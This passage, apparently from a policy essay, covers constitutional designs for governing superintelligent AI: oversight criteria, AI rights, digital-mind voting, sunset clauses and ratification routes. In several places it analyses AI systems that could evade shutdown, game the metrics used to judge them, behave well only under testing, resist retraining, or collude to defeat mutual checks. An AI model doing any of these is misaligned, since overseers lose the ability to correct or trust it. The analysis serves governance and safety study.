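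| Subsidiarity | Limit the official to work that lower levels cannot do | The AI does almost everything better, so its powers grow |
| Resilience | Carry on if the official fails | Everyone may depend on a single system |

Rost applies these criteria to a hypothetical "bounded superintelligent authority", a single AI system that is far better than any person or institution at most of the work of government. The constitution limits it to one field, such as monitoring existential risks, and leaves everything else to national and local governments. People can suspend, replace or abolish it, and they must reauthorise it periodically. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, so the failures he finds do not depend on it being hostile.

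He compares the superintelligent authority with a central bank. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its governor, see whether prices are rising and appoint someone else. A strong check can therefore make up for a weak one. Under the superintelligent authority, however, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on whether overseers can judge its decisions for themselves, so all three fail if they can't.

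Three checks that each miss 20% of bad decisions would together let through only 0.8% (0.2^3) if they failed independently, but 20% if they failed in the same cases. Adding committees would not help if they all relied on the same inadequate understanding, just as adding council members would not help if they all took advice from one AI model.

Rost distinguishes between AI reasoning that people cannot see and reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw all of it. Better research tools could solve the first problem but not the second. People might instead judge a superintelligent official by its results, as patients judge a surgeon, but the official could influence the statistics used to judge it. It could also change events so much that nobody could tell what would have happened otherwise. For example, if it claimed that closing 50 laboratories had prevented a pandemic, the absence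 of a pandemic would not prove that the closures had worked.

Shutdown raises a similar difficulty, because an authority capable enough to be worth appointing might also be able to avoid being switched off. Engineers would have to build restraints it could not escape or train it to accept correction, and nobody has shown how to do either at that level of ability. Such a system might conclude for itself, as Rost allows, that it governs better if people trust it, but a constitution should not depend on this.

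Rost thinks better institutions might solve two of the problems. Several AI systems could check each other, so that government does not depend on any single one. A court could enforce the limits on the authority's powers. But legislatures might give the authority more work because it had done well, a crisis might push it beyond its mandate, and connected problems might make it unclear where the mandate ends. The drafter would need a limit that ordinary laws cannot change, emergency rules written in advance, and judges who do not depend on the authority's analysis. Rost believes legitimacy and non-domination require new political theory, because existing theory assumes that people can understand whoever governs them.

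One objection is that criteria taken from democratic theory will reject a ruler nobody understands, whatever good it does. Rost replies that the same criteria give mixed results for existing institutions, and that central banks, for instance, do well on accountability. The criteria therefore do not rule out every unelected body, but a superintelligent authority might never be able to meet them. Someone who cares only about saving lives might reasonably accept an authority that failed on legitimacy, but would still need some way to know that it was saving them.

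Using several AI systems to check each other is also less safe than it sounds, because they might coordinate in ways nobody intended, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did. Rost's most useful suggestion for a drafter is to restrict an AI official to matters whose outcomes people can assess. Under this rule, the official could search for hidden data centres but could not decide how much extinction risk to accept in return for new medicines.

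### Teaching AI human values

Czarnecki wants superintelligence to become humanity's friend by inheriting democratic principles and what he calls universal values. He wants to reform democracy first partly because an AI system could hardly learn good democratic principles from a democracy that works badly. But the Federal Trust notice does not explain how the system would inherit these principles and values.

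One existing method is to write a document of principles, which developers also call a constitution, and train a model to follow it. The model revises its answers to fit the document and then learns from feedback based on it. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) assume this works and ask who should write the document, using Denmark as their example. They propose marking each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. For a contested provision, the document would include the minority's version beside the majority's.

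Their proposal shows a problem with Czarnecki's "universal" values. Most people favour both free speech and respect for religion, but they disagree about whether someone may insult a prophet. If Danes need a way to record such disagreements, the whole world needs one even more. In a computer simulation, Beltoft and colleagues found that their process could withstand bad faith from half of the participating citizens if three-quarters of the committee members acted in good faith. But finding such a committee would be the hardest part, especially when governments have a strong interest in choosing its members.

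A model might follow even a perfect document only during tests, so people could not tell from the document what the model had learned. Democratic principles also do not settle how a superintelligence should treat people. A system that sincerely believed in political equality might conclude that it deserved a vote, or a million votes if it ran as a million copies.

In *Participatory Framework for a Global AGI Constitution*, Smitsman, Goertzel and colleagues want people to act as parents to any AI minds that emerge, rather than control or exploit them. A global council could intervene against imminent threats. They also call for ethical standards that weigh the danger of letting a harmful superintelligence keep running against the loss of a new form of intelligence, but they do not say which should prevail. The council would need an answer before an emergency. It could stop the system but keep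 its files, so that people could restart the system if the council had made a mistake.

### Assis's Gardener Federation

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lucas Assis, an independent researcher in Brazil, argues that a constitution should work without relying on the good character of people or AI. In his Gardener Federation, a registered AI system could object if an order conflicted with commitments the system had already put on record. It would have to prove the conflict, and a review would follow, but it would have no vote or veto. A separate bureau would have to argue against every recommendation from the federation's superintelligence.

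His most original rule, which nobody could amend, is that reversing a decision must take no more resources than making it did, adjusted for the decision's scale and speed. Software would work out in advance how to undo each decision and block any it could not undo.

Assis proposes a temporary emergency office modelled on the Roman dictatorship. A two-thirds vote in each of two governing bodies would activate a digital key that gives one person or AI system command for exactly 72 hours. A random draw would choose the holder from a list of 7 to 20 approved candidates. Everyone who voted for activation would immediately give up their official roles until an inquiry had judged the outcome. The holder could not use the key to change the constitution or extend the 72 hours, and the system would permanently record every command.

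This design would make it hard to keep emergency power by delaying a vote. But an expired key would not stop soldiers from obeying a commander they preferred, as Sulla's soldiers did. Many physical acts also cannot be reversed. If software cancelled an order to close a hospital, that would not revive patients who died while it was closed. Applied strictly, the reversibility rule could block the destruction of smallpox stocks, because nobody could easily recreate them. Refusing to act can also have irreversible effects, for instance if the software blocked an order to shut down a spreading AI system.

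Assis admits that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, cannot honestly produce the formal proofs his objection procedure requires, so the systems most likely to need the procedure might have no protection. He also admits that he has not set the thresholds for declaring an emergency. He says the plan cannot be put into effect today because a rule against capture restricts the organisations best able to build its technology. A drafter could still adopt a weaker form of his reversibility rule that requires officials to publish a plan for undoing each major decision or explain why none exists.

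### AI rights as a source of safety

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that people would be safer if capable AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue for damages. They consider systems that are at least as capable as people and have somewhat different goals. The company that owned such a system would want to switch it off or retrain it, so the system would have a reason to resist. Each side might attack before the other did.

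They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. In this invented example, the first number in each cell is the benefit to people and the second the benefit to the AI system.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| People attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

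If the AI keeps the peace, people get a payoff of 4 by attacking and only 3 by keeping the peace. If the AI attacks, people get 1 by fighting back and 0 by not fighting back. The AI faces the same choice, so both attack and each gets 1.

Suppose peace also allows trade worth 1 a year to each side for ten years. Each side then gets 13 from peace, more than the 4 it could gain by attacking. Contract rights make this trade possible, because each side can sue if the other breaks a small bargain, such as trading computing time for a medicine. Property rights let the AI system keep what it earns, and the right to sue for damage prevents people from robbing it by threatening to destroy it.

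Salib and Goldstein do not think that punishing AI systems would work as well as trading with them, because a system that already expects people to switch it off has little more to lose. They also think that a right not to be switched off would not be enough on its own, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI grew more powerful. Such a right would also benefit AI systems only at people's expense, whereas trade benefits both.

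But even in the example with trade, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking, since it gets 1 instead of nothing, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. Both sides also have to believe that trade will continue, which depends on whether people still have something to sell.

Salib and Goldstein answer with the economic idea of comparative advantage. Suppose a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. Doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she hires the slower accountant. Similarly, an AI system short of chips might pay people to maintain its computers so that it could use its chips for more valuable work. But if it were short of energy, it would have a reason to take the energy people need to live, and Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument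 would then fail.

Chesterman raises a different objection to legal personality, which is that it could help companies avoid liability. If a self-driving car were legally responsible for its own accidents, its manufacturer could direct victims to sue the car, which would own nothing. Property rights would partly solve this by letting AI systems own money to pay damages, but a company could still leave its systems with too little. The constitution should therefore make developers liable for any damages that their systems cannot pay.

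The case for these rights becomes stronger as people lose the ability to control AI by other means. Granting these rights too early could help companies avoid responsibility, but waiting too long might leave people with little to offer AI systems. During the transition, a federation could try limited contracts with a few AI systems and hold their earnings in trust. The federation should keep its power to halt dangerous systems, and if it used that power unlawfully, it should compensate the affected system from federal funds. Property rights should not exempt an AI system from licensing, because a system that could buy unlimited computing hardware might escape the limits on AI training.

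### One mind, one vote

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers AI systems that have conscious experiences and desires and can make their own decisions. If such minds matter morally, excluding them from politics might be a serious injustice. But anyone with enough hardware could copy one quickly, so their population could grow as much in a few years as a human population does in centuries. If each had a vote, they could soon control the government and the laws on property.

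If the federation gave votes to 100 million digital minds and their number doubled every six months, they would match 8 billion people after about 6.3 doublings, or a little over three years.

| Years after they get the vote | Digital minds (billions) | Share of all voters, if every human votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 17% |
| 3 | 6.4 | 44% |
| 4 | 25.6 | 76% |
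| 5 | 102.4 | 93% |

Requiring a larger majority would gain little time. Digital minds would make up two-thirds of voters after about three years and eight months, and four-fifths only six months later. A shortage of chips or electricity might slow their growth, but even if their number doubled every two years, they would outnumber people in under 13 years. A company could also create millions of loyal voters before an election and delete them afterwards.

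Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether people would accept a proposed rule for digital minds if it applied to themselves and they could reproduce as digital minds can. They think if parents could make a baby from garden waste every few minutes, society would limit births or make parents put aside money for each child. If people could clone themselves instantly, the law might make them share their votes with their clones. Applying similar rules to digital minds would then not be mere prejudice.

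If an original shared its vote with its copies, the digital minds would keep 1.2% of the total vote no matter how fast they multiplied. After five years, each would have 1/1,024 of a vote. That seems fair for copies that still think alike, but less fair for copies that have lived apart for decades. A company could also avoid the rule by training slightly different models and calling each one new.

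A limit on copying would let every digital mind keep a full vote. At 1% growth a year, 100 million digital minds would take about 440 years to reach 8 billion. But the federation would have to find illegal copies on ordinary computers, which could require the kind of surveillance that makes a world government dangerous. The limit would also restrict reproduction, which most people consider a basic freedom.

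The constitution could instead give digital minds a fixed share of the seats, say 10%. If there were 100 million digital minds at first, each would have about nine times as much representation as a person, but less than a hundredth as much after five years of growth in their numbers. Lebanon's experience suggests that fixed shares can become dangerous as populations change. From 1943, Christians had six seats in its parliament for every five held by Muslims, a ratio based on the 1932 census, the country's last official one. Muslims came to resent their smaller share, and the two groups received equal numbers of seats only under the 1989 agreement that helped end a 15-year civil war.

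Separate chambers for people and digital minds would let each group block laws it could not accept, so neither could dominate the other. But the digital chamber could then block the shutdown of a dangerous AI system. Separate chambers can also disguise inequality. From 1984 to 1994, South Africa's parliament had one chamber each for white, Coloured and Indian members, but white members could outvote the others in any important dispute, and the Black majority had no chamber.

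No remedy works if people cannot agree on what counts as one mind. A single model might run as a million temporary copies in the morning and none at night. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, a response to later work by Bostrom and Shulman, objects that they adapt human rights to AI without noticing that the underlying concepts may no longer apply. The difficulty of defining one mind is a good reason not to give any AI system a vote during the transition period. If people later decide to give AI systems votes, it is probably safest to set a fixed limit on the share of the vote that all digital minds hold together, so that nobody could increase it by making copies.

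Shulman and Bostrom think humans and digital minds could both do extremely well. If AI made the world vastly richer, people could be much better off than today with only 0.01% of all resources, leaving 99.99% for digital minds. An agreement to share resources this way would be hard to keep once one side far outnumbered the other. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to preserve it. But anyone able to design digital voters to support human rights could also design them to support a dictator.

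### Ending the transition period

Czarnecki's temporary government would end only when somebody declared superintelligence safe. A single declaration might come too early for some dangers and too late for others, so the constitution could instead give each temporary power its own sunset clause.

The Patriot Act suggests that sunset clauses work slowly. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave investigators wider access to business records under a provision due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress renewed the provision several times, and it lapsed for good only in 2020. But Congress had to reconsider the provision each time it was due to expire. In 2013 the public learned that officials had used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and Congress ended that practice when the provision next came up for renewal, in 2015.

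A world constitution could combine different rules, as in this example with placeholder numbers.

| Part of the constitution | If nobody acts | What it takes to change this |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary powers, such as limits on AI research | They end after ten years | 60% of the assembly can renew them for five years |
| An AI system's office | It ends after three years | A majority can renew it after an independent review |
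| Seats, courts and permanent powers | They continue | Two-thirds of the assembly, in two votes with an election between them |
| Basic rights and regular elections | They continue | Two-thirds can strengthen them, but nobody can weaken them |
| The ban on votes for AI systems | It continues | Two-thirds of the assembly and of member states, in two votes ten years apart |

Under the 60% rule, just over 40% of the assembly could end a temporary power, so India, China and the United States would need many allies to end controls on their own laboratories. Before each vote, independent experts should publish a report on how the danger has changed since the last one. For AI, they could report whether inspectors were still finding dangerous models and whether people had been able to stop every system they tried to.

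### Lock-in and capture

Entrenched clauses, which are harder to amend than the rest of a constitution or cannot be amended at all, protect people from a temporary majority. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or weaken the protection of human dignity, because its drafters had seen the Nazis use legal procedures to destroy the previous one. More recently, Viktor Orbán's party in Hungary showed how quickly one party can rewrite a constitution if a single two-thirds vote is enough.

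But drafters can also entrench something terrible. In March 1861, the US Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently prevented the federal government from abolishing slavery in the states. Only a few states ratified it before the Civil War made it irrelevant, and another amendment abolished slavery in 1865. If the earlier amendment had taken effect and people had obeyed it, later generations could not have lawfully corrected it. A world constitution could make a similar mistake about AI, for example by permanently declaring all AI systems to be property when some can suffer.

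In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied constitutions written since 1789. They found that constitutions typically lasted about 19 years, and that only about a fifth lasted 50 years. Constitutions tended to last longer if many groups had helped to write them, if they were fairly detailed, and if people could amend them without too much difficulty. Amendment lets people adapt a constitution to new circumstances when they might otherwise have to replace it.

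These are correlations, and countries that can agree on amendments may be more stable anyway. A lasting constitution is also not always a good one, since a tyranny's can last too. But the findings are a reason not to make most of a world constitution nearly impossible to amend. When a national constitution fails, the country usually writes another while its neighbours carry on, but if a world constitution failed, rival governments might seize the federation inspectors' weapons and the pathogens they had confiscated.

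Sweden amends its constitution by two majority votes with an election between them, so voters can remove politicians who try to change the rules for their own benefit. This seems a good model for most of a world constitution, with a two-thirds threshold for changes to the structure of government. But the delay would not protect against a population that could grow quickly by copying itself. Digital minds that doubled every six months would become 256 times as numerous in the four years between two elections. The rule on who may vote therefore needs the strongest protection, because anyone who can change the electorate can eventually change every other rule.

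Regular reviews could help people notice capture. Beltoft and colleagues suggest revisiting contested provisions on fixed dates and looking for groups whose views are always in the minority version. A world constitution could keep the same kind of record. If African members had lost every dispute about AI licensing for 20 years, for example, reviewers should ask whether the rules were unfair to them.

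Reviews can also achieve little. Since 1846, New York's constitution has required the state to ask voters every 20 years whether to call a convention to revise it. In 2017, more than 80% voted no, partly because many feared losing rights they already had. A review of the world constitution should therefore let people change one part of it without putting basic rights at risk.

### A long reflection

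Some decisions may be impossible to correct under any amendment rule. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have suggested that, once humanity is reasonably safe, it should spend a long time thinking before making irreversible choices about its future. This long reflection, as they call it, might last for centuries. People could use the time to investigate questions such as whether AI systems are conscious and what sort of world would be worth creating.

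In 1789 most governments accepted slavery, and none let women vote on the same terms as men. If people then had settled humanity's future permanently, they would probably have built those beliefs into it. People today may be making moral mistakes that are just as serious.

But a government strong enough to stop everyone from making irreversible choices for centuries could itself become permanent. Robin Hanson has criticised the long reflection for this reason. Waiting can also do harm. If some AI systems can suffer, they could be mistreated throughout a century of discussion, and people who might have benefited from new technology would die in the meantime.

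A federation could apply the idea to a short list of choices instead of stopping all change. It might require a delay of at least 30 years before anyone could abolish elections within a member state, put an AI system in permanent command of armed forces, or send self-copying machines to other stars. Lifting the ban on votes for AI systems could require the same minimum delay. In the meantime, AI systems that might be conscious could have human guardians and protection from cruelty, because withdrawing those safeguards later would be far easier than undoing a century of suffering.

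## Founding the federation and getting it ratified

Rules about who may vote or who may halt an AI model have no legal force until somebody adopts them, and nobody today has the authority to adopt a constitution for the whole world. Campaigners and governments have tried or proposed four ways around this problem.

| Route | Who convenes | Who drafts | Who ratifies | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
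| Amending the UN Charter | The General Assembly, plus nine Security Council members for a full review | The Assembly or a review conference | Two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council | A few minor amendments, no review conference |
| A citizens' assembly | Private campaigners | A small commission | Voters, governments and universities | A finished constitution that no country has ratified |
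| Enlarging the European Union | EU governments | A convention, then the governments | Every member state | French and Dutch voters rejected a constitution in 2005 |
| A convention of willing states | A few governments | Delegates from the states taking part | An agreed number of states | It created the United States, but no world federation so far |

### Amending the UN Charter

Nearly every country already belongs to the UN, so the simplest route in theory is to turn the UN into a federation, as Clark and Sohn proposed. *Chapter XVIII* of the UN Charter contains two procedures for changing it. Under Article 108, two-thirds of the General Assembly can adopt an amendment. Under Article 109, two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine of the Security Council's 15 members can call a conference to review the whole Charter. Each country has one vote at the conference, which can recommend changes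 by a two-thirds majority. Under either procedure, changes take effect only after two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States), have ratified them.

An amendment to the UN Charter binds every member, even those that oppose it, so 129 ratifications could bring the other 64 countries into the federation. But any one of the five permanent members can block an amendment that the other 192 countries want. The delegates who wrote the Charter also accepted that a country could leave the UN over an amendment it could not tolerate.

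In Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter* (2026), a supporter of reform describes Article 109 as part of a bargain in which smaller countries accepted the veto in 1945 on the understanding that they could reopen the question within ten years. The Charter put a review conference on the Assembly's agenda for 1955 and lowered the requirement for calling one at that session to a simple majority, plus seven votes in the Security Council. According to the US State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs*, American officials expected outright opposition only from the Soviet bloc but knew that many Commonwealth and west European governments had doubts about the timing.

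In November 1955 the Assembly decided that a conference "shall be held at an appropriate time". The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1957) explains that the Assembly also appointed a committee of all UN members to consider a time and place. The UN Security Council's *Security Council resolution 110 (1955)* (1955) endorsed the decision in December 1955. It passed by nine votes to one, with one abstention, so the Soviet Union could not stop it. The conference has still not met, 71 years after the Assembly's decision.

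Permanent members of the Security Council sometimes ratify changes they first opposed. Ryan (2026), in *Reviewing the UN Charter*, points to the General Assembly's 1963 decision to enlarge the Council from 11 members to 15. France and the Soviet Union voted against it, and Britain and the United States abstained. All five permanent members had ratified it by August 1965, apparently because newly independent countries had become too numerous to ignore. But the change did not affect the veto, and the other changes in the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* also only adjusted numbers of seats or votes.

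Interest in a review conference has grown. Brazil, India and South Africa called for one in 2024, and Japan's prime minister told the Assembly in September 2026 that the Charter needed reviewing. Ryan thinks a conference would be worthwhile even if the permanent members rejected its proposals, because governments could still agree on declarations and on how to interpret the existing text. Such agreements might make the veto more embarrassing to use, but they would not give inspectors the right to enter laboratories.

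In *A UN-blessed but democratic world constituent assembly?*, Guerreschi (2007), a campaigner for global democracy, tried to find a way around the Security Council veto. Perhaps 30 countries with a fifth of the world's people would first form a caucus in the General Assembly. Once half of all UN members, with half of the world's people, had joined, they would have the General Assembly set up a constituent assembly to write a constitution. The General Assembly can create subsidiary bodies without the Security Council's consent. Countries whose voters approved the rules for electing the constituent assembly would have to accept the constitution it wrote, and would face severe economic penalties if they left within ten years.

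The General Assembly cannot give a subsidiary body powers it lacks, so the constitution would bind only countries that had agreed to it. Under Guerreschi's plan, voters would also commit themselves before anyone had written the text. A drafter could keep the caucus but schedule the referendums for after the constituent assembly has finished.

### A citizens' assembly

Private campaigners have already adopted a world constitution. In 1958 the American economist Thane Read began an appeal for countries to send delegates to a world constitutional convention. Martin Luther King and several Nobel laureates signed it. After preparatory meetings in Denver, Milan and Geneva, about 200 delegates from 27 countries met at Interlaken in Switzerland in August 1968, and moved to Wolfach in West Germany a week later. The recent Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia kept the east European delegates away.

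In Milan the organisers had argued about whether delegates from governments or from the people should have more power. This mattered little in the end, because no government had promised to accept the result. At Wolfach the delegates set up a drafting commission, and four of its members wrote most of the text in early 1972 from a 19-page outline by the American campaigner Philip Isely. After two rounds of drafts and comments, 138 delegates from 25 countries reviewed the draft clause by clause at Innsbruck in June 1977 and unanimously adopted it as the Constitution for the Federation of Earth.

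The organisers then sent copies of the constitution to the UN, national governments and universities. They asked voters to ratify it by referendum, legislatures to ratify it and choose members for the House of Nations, and universities and churches to nominate candidates for the third house. Many individuals have signed it since, but no country has ratified it. Democratic World Federalists' *Pondicherry Declaration*, from a session of the Provisional World Parliament, calls for a fifth constituent assembly to update and ratify the text.

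Voters had not elected the delegates at Innsbruck, so no parliament or court had any reason to treat their decision as law. Another unelected assembly would probably fail for the same reason. But even electing the delegates might not be enough. In 2011 a council of 25 Icelanders, whom voters had originally elected for the task, drafted a new constitution, and two-thirds of voters supported it in an advisory referendum the next year. Iceland's parliament, which had to pass it, never did. Citizens may be good at drafting, but before they start, they need a commitment from whoever will ratify the text.

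### The European Union as a nucleus

Czarnecki thinks there is no time to build a new world organisation with enough economic, technological and military power to act as a government. According to the Federal Trust notice, he compared ten existing organisations that might gradually turn into his Human Federation and chose the European Union. The EU would first have to become a European Federation, as part of the reform of democracy he wanted by about 2030. The notice does not name the other nine, but the EU has clear advantages over the best-known alternatives. NATO has armies but no elected legislature with power to make laws, and the UN's permanent Security Council members can veto its resolutions. The EU has a directly elected parliament, a court whose rulings national judges apply, and long experience of admitting new members.

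The idea of uniting Europe first is almost as old as the modern campaign for world federation. The Union of European Federalists (UEF, 2025) recounts that world federalists and European federalists separated at a meeting in Montreux in 1947. The world federalists thought nuclear weapons made a world federation the priority. The European federalists wanted to overcome Europe's divisions after the war, and saw a European federation as a first step towards a world one.

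The EU has tried once to adopt a constitution. In December 2001 its leaders called a convention of 105 politicians, mostly from national parliaments, national governments and the European Parliament, who spent well over a year on a draft. The governments amended the draft and signed it in October 2004, but every member state had to ratify it. Spanish voters approved it in February 2005, but 55% of French voters rejected it that May, and 62% of Dutch voters rejected it three days later. In polls after the votes, French opponents most often cited fear for jobs, while Dutch opponents most often said they lacked information.

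The governments put most of the same changes into an ordinary treaty, the Treaty of Lisbon, and dropped the word "constitution". Irish voters rejected the treaty in 2008 and approved it in a second vote in 2009. The process took eight years and still did not produce a federation. Czarnecki's timetable now leaves about four years for a much larger change.

The EU has not come much closer since. Treaty changes still need every member's consent. UEF (2026) describes the Union as an international organisation that is not yet a sovereign power and is still waiting for treaty reform and a federal constitution. Some campaigners hope that enlargement will force treaty reform. *Bigger and better*, the programme of the pan-European party Volt Europa, aims for at least 35 members by 2030 and calls for treaty reform alongside Ukraine's entry.

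Even a union of 35 would be far from a world federation. The EU's 27 members have about 5% of the world's people, and the treaty allows only European states to apply. European governments turned Morocco down in 1987 because it was not a European state. A European federation could still show other countries how to run a federal AI inspectorate, or write model laws for them. But it would have to change its rule on who may join before it could become the nucleus of a world federation. That change would need the consent of voters, who might not want to share a parliament with India.

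### Annapolis and Philadelphia

A group of willing states can found a federation without unanimity. In the 1780s the 13 American states could amend their Articles of Confederation only if all of them agreed, and Rhode Island alone had blocked a federal import tax in 1782. In September 1786, 12 delegates from five states met at Annapolis to discuss trade. That was too few states to settle anything, so they called for a second convention with a wider task.

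Congress approved the second convention on condition that it only revise the Articles. The 55 delegates who met in Philadelphia from May to September 1787 wrote a new constitution instead. It would take effect once nine states had ratified it, and only among the states that ratified. The delegates sent it to specially elected conventions because the state legislatures stood to lose power. The ninth state ratified in June 1788, and the new government started work the following spring.

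The lower threshold made ratification much more likely. If each of the 13 states had independently had an 80% chance of ratifying, the chance of all 13 doing so would have been 5.5% (0.8^13), compared with about 90% for at least nine.

In *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention lead to the ...*, Guerreschi and Savio want to repeat this procedure for AI. As few as seven states from different parts of the world would design the process and attract dozens more. They would then convene an assembly on AI and digital communications, whose charter would become binding once 65% of the participating states ratified it. The assembly would also create a consortium to build the most capable safe AI. The United States and China could join at any time on equal terms, or with somewhat more power than other members. Guerreschi and Savio think that if the two countries stayed out, the members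 would still have more leverage over them together than separately.

The analogy fits the procedure better than the circumstances. The American states had just fought a war together and already shared a Congress. Virginia, the most populous state, had called the Annapolis meeting, whereas an AI convention of seven smaller countries would start without the two most important ones, the United States and China. Guerreschi and Savio hoped that a summit in Geneva in June 2024 would serve the same purpose as the Annapolis meeting. More than two years later, the main negotiations on AI are between the United States and China.

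Nine ratifications might not have been enough even in 1788. Without Virginia and New York, the new union would have had less than three-quarters of the country's people, and New York would have separated New England from the rest. Both ratified within five weeks of the ninth state, New York by only 30 votes to 27. Rhode Island ratified only in 1790, after the US Senate had voted to cut off its trade. A world federation could put similar pressure on a small country, but hardly on the United States or China.

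### A one-month convention

Forethought has published a plan for a convention just before an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI speeds up technological progress as dramatically as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Its author calls the plan work in progress and does not expect to develop it further. Governments would agree in advance on a threshold for the start of this period, and a panel of experts would decide whether AI had crossed it, using benchmarks for AI ability, investment and economic growth as guides. The panel should act before AI poses a serious risk of taking over, and before one country becomes so powerful that the others can no longer deter it.

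The United States would commit to pausing the most advanced AI development for a month once the panel announced its decision, and would host a convention during that month. Countries could send delegates if they also paused, let others verify the pause, and did not try to steal AI models. The delegates would draft treaties on AI and on problems that AI would soon make urgent, such as new weapons, claims to resources in space, the rights of digital minds, and how to preserve democracy once machines can do the work of soldiers and police. If a month was too short, the delegates could extend it.

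The author expects the moment to be better than an earlier one because more politicians would see the danger, people would know more about what was coming, and AI systems could help the delegates think. A fixed event would also turn a gradual change into something governments and the public could prepare for. Researchers might enforce the pause by refusing to work if the United States broke its promise.

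One objection is that the leading country would gain more by carrying on. The author replies that a pause would reduce the risk that rivals steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack first, and that leaders may fear losing their own positions in the upheaval. A rival could use the month to catch up or steal a model, but the author thinks most countries would gain more from taking part. The plan assumes that the leader is well over a month ahead. The author admits that if the lead were only a few months, even a one-month pause might give up too much of it.

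Enforcement is harder, because the United States might soon become powerful enough to ignore whatever it had signed. The author answers that it might keep its word anyway, or that the delegates could require further AI development to take place in an international project. The project seems a much better protection, since a promise would be worth little if only the United States had the means to enforce it. But other countries would have to help run the project and have access to its models from the start.

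The plan could also fail if AI went from the threshold to overwhelming ability within weeks, because the convention would begin too late. The author considers this very unlikely and suggests an automatic pause in case it happens. If progress took many years, ordinary politics could be enough, though a convention would do little harm. A commenter on the plan warns that governments might wait for an intelligence explosion that never comes and neglect the dangers of gradual progress. The author considers regulating each problem now the strongest alternative, but thinks an approaching convention would encourage such regulation anyway.

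Past conventions suggest that a month is enough time to finalize a draft, but not to write one from scratch. Delegates in San Francisco took two months in 1945 to finish the UN Charter, even though they started from a draft that the great powers had negotiated the year before. A month would therefore be useful mainly to people who arrived with a complete draft. That draft could be a federal constitution instead of a set of treaties. However, the author expects the United States to keep most control and thinks a plan that gave other countries much more power would be far less feasible.

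### How many ratifications are enough

If the drafters copied the UN's two-thirds rule without the permanent members' veto, 129 states could start the federation. Coalitions of that size do form without the major powers. In May 2026, 141 countries supported a UN resolution on governments' legal duties over climate change, according to 24 Chasa's *Общото събрание на ООН подкрепи становище на Международния съд*. The United States and Russia voted against it, and India abstained. Ratifying a constitution is much more demanding than voting for a nonbinding resolution, but 141 states would be more than enough to start the federation.

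A federation of those 141 countries would have very little control over AI. In 2025 Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their dataset of AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. They estimated that the dataset covered only 10–20% of the world total, so these shares are rough. The table combines them with the UN's population figures for 2025.

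| Who has ratified | States | Share of the world's people | Share of AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 129 least populous states | 129 | 9% | 10% at most |
| All except the United States and China | 191 | 79% | 10% |
| All except the United States | 192 | 96% | 25% |
| All except China | 192 | 83% | 85% |

Ratification by 129 states would satisfy the two-thirds rule while leaving at least 90% of AI compute outside the federation. Adding a population requirement would not help much, because 191 states with nearly four-fifths of the world's people would still have only a tenth of the compute.

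A treaty can take effect after a set number of states ratify it, or only after particular states do. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, needed only 60 ratifications and took effect in 2002, four years after its adoption, but the United States, China, Russia and India have still not joined. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 required ratification by 44 named states with nuclear technology. Several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it, and the treaty is still not in force after 30 years.

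The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that accounted for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States, with 36%, refused to join in 2001, the treaty could not reach 55% without Russia, which had 17%. Russia ratified in 2004, after the EU had agreed terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization. Designers of a similar threshold for AI would need to avoid giving one country this much power over everything else the federation might do.

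One solution is to let the federation begin without the major powers but delay its power to license AI training. With placeholder numbers, the clause might read:

1. The federation begins when at least 65 states, with at least half of the world's people, have ratified this constitution.
2. From then on it may hold elections, run courts, inspect laboratories in member states, and halt any AI model there that has escaped human control.
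3. It may require licences for AI training once its members have at least 90% of the world's advanced AI compute.
4. Independent auditors publish each country's share every year, counting chips where they are installed.
5. If members have not reached 90% after ten years, any member may leave on six months' notice.

On the 2025 figures, any compute threshold above 25% requires the United States to join, and any threshold above 85% requires China too. Item 3 therefore gives each of them a veto over licensing. This seems tolerable, because neither would accept limits on its own laboratories while the other's continued without them, whatever the constitution required. Unlike a permanent member of the Security Council, a country would also lose its veto if its share of the chips shrank enough. But a third country could gain a veto by building enough data centres, so the drafters might count only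 chips installed before a fixed date when deciding whether members had reached 90% for the first time.

Item 4 would be hard to apply. Governments may hide military computers, and American companies own data centres in other countries. Counting chips by location suits inspectors, who have to enter a building, but the owner could move the work elsewhere. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, is not a UN member, and China would object to its joining as a state. The drafters would have to find another way to bring its factories under the rules.

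### Why the major powers might refuse

The hardest objection to any of these routes is that the countries whose membership matters most have the strongest reasons to stay out. If a federation made other countries' laboratories safer, the United States and China would benefit without joining. If it also slowed those laboratories down, American and Chinese companies would move further ahead. The leading country might expect AI to give it a lasting military and economic advantage, which it would have to give up for a minority of the votes if it joined.

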